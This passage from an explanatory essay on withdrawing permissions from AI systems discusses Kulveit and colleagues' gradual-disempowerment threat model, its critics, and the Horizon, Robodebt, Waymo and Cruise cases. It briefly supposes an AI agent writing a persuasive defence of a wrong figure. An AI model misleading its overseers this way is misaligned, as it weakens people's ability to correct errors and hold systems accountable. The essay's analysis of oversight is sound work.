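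The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation. In 2023, a royal commission severely criticised several former ministers and senior officials. The following year, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct.

Higher costs of stopping explain only part of these delays. The Post Office badly underestimated H because it trusted Horizon's figures. In both countries, the institution that could stop the system also bore little of the harm. An AI agent could make such misplaced trust more likely, because it can write a persuasive defence of a wrong figure. It could also make these errors easier to correct if the people it accuses have a right to see its records.

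### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the problem from single institutions to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. AI would only have to become a better or cheaper replacement for people in almost every role.

People influence institutions such as governments and companies deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and also because those institutions cannot work without them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers who will then spend their wages. In the United States, pay accounts for about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending for about 70 per cent of demand. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does most to keep institutions serving human interests, and that we overlook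 it because we have never been without it.

If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. It would then have less reason to educate its citizens or fear their anger, and automated police could replace officers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their people. Measures that protect people in one area could also leave people weaker in another. For example, if the government supported everyone who lost their job, people would still have an income, but they would rely on a government that no longer depended on them.

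The bakery owner can always revoke the permission and hesitates only because of the disruption it would cause. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the disruption from stopping grows while voters and workers lose the means to insist on it. Companies that profit from AI would meanwhile have more money to spend on lobbying against stopping.

The argument is strongest on incentives that already exist, such as companies lobbying against rules that would reduce their profits, and weaker on how far the process would go. Oil wealth has not made Norway undemocratic, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil. Countries that already have free elections and independent courts might likewise keep them even if people's labour lost much of its value, though oil never replaced Norway's workers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues propose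 ways to tell whether the process has started, including tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account contains only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards disaster and nobody seriously opposes it. In Jedlička's view, people react to what they believe a technology will do, as bank customers do when they withdraw their money after hearing a rumour of bankruptcy. Fear of losing power to AI could therefore start strikes, political movements or bans long before AI was capable of taking over, and the conflict might itself be the greater disruption.

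The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that each defence is under pressure from elsewhere, for example when companies use their profits to change public opinion. But they give no example of resistance succeeding, and Jedlička is right that the history of technology has many. Jedlička's own list of social forces also includes attachment to AI and "lock-in", in which early choices become hard to change, and both would work against resistance.

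A different objection concerns speed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what the models can do. New drugs, for example, still have to go through clinical trials, however fast AI discovers them. They also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and its results on open-ended work. If that gap lasts, employers will still need people for open-ended work, and those people will keep some bargaining power.

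Narayanan and Kapoor take the same view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that safety concerns slow its adoption where mistakes are most serious. Slow adoption gives courts and legislatures time to write rules, and firms time to learn which tasks they should not delegate to AI.

Slow adoption does not by itself rule out the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is gradual. A bakery that takes ten years to hand over its purchasing may end up just as dependent as one that takes two. Institutions can also be slow to withdraw a system, as the Post Office was. Kulveit and Kapoor's groups disagree mainly about whether people will still have necessary work to do at the end of the process. Nobody can settle that yet, but Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform rather than relying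 on existing institutions to cope unaided. They say the most neglected defence against AI's risks is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which for the bakery would mean having an employee who can still order flour.

### Driverless cars on the freeway

Governments sometimes withdraw permissions from machines that many people use. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo said nobody was hurt. The company then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

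Several things made this easier than stopping the bakery's agent in its third year. California withdrew one permission and left the others in place, so most passengers could still travel, if more slowly. Waymo had opened freeway trips to the public only a year earlier, so few people could have reorganised their lives around them. The state also knew which company to order off the road, and the officials who made the decision would not themselves lose by it. A regulator in that position can act when H for the public is high, even if the company would rather continue.

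California has withdrawn a broader permission before. In October 2023 it suspended all driverless trips by Waymo's competitor Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Regulators also accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise was a small service in a city with buses, taxis and Waymo, so its passengers had alternatives. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later.

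Barring Waymo from city streets today would be a hard decision. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is roughly right, sending passengers back to human drivers would injure some of them, and regulators would have to weigh those injuries before withdrawing permission. Withdrawal would do more harm if people had sold their cars or taxi drivers had found other work. Regulators can limit this harm by licensing roads, cities and weather conditions separately, so that they can respond to a fault in one of them without stopping every car.
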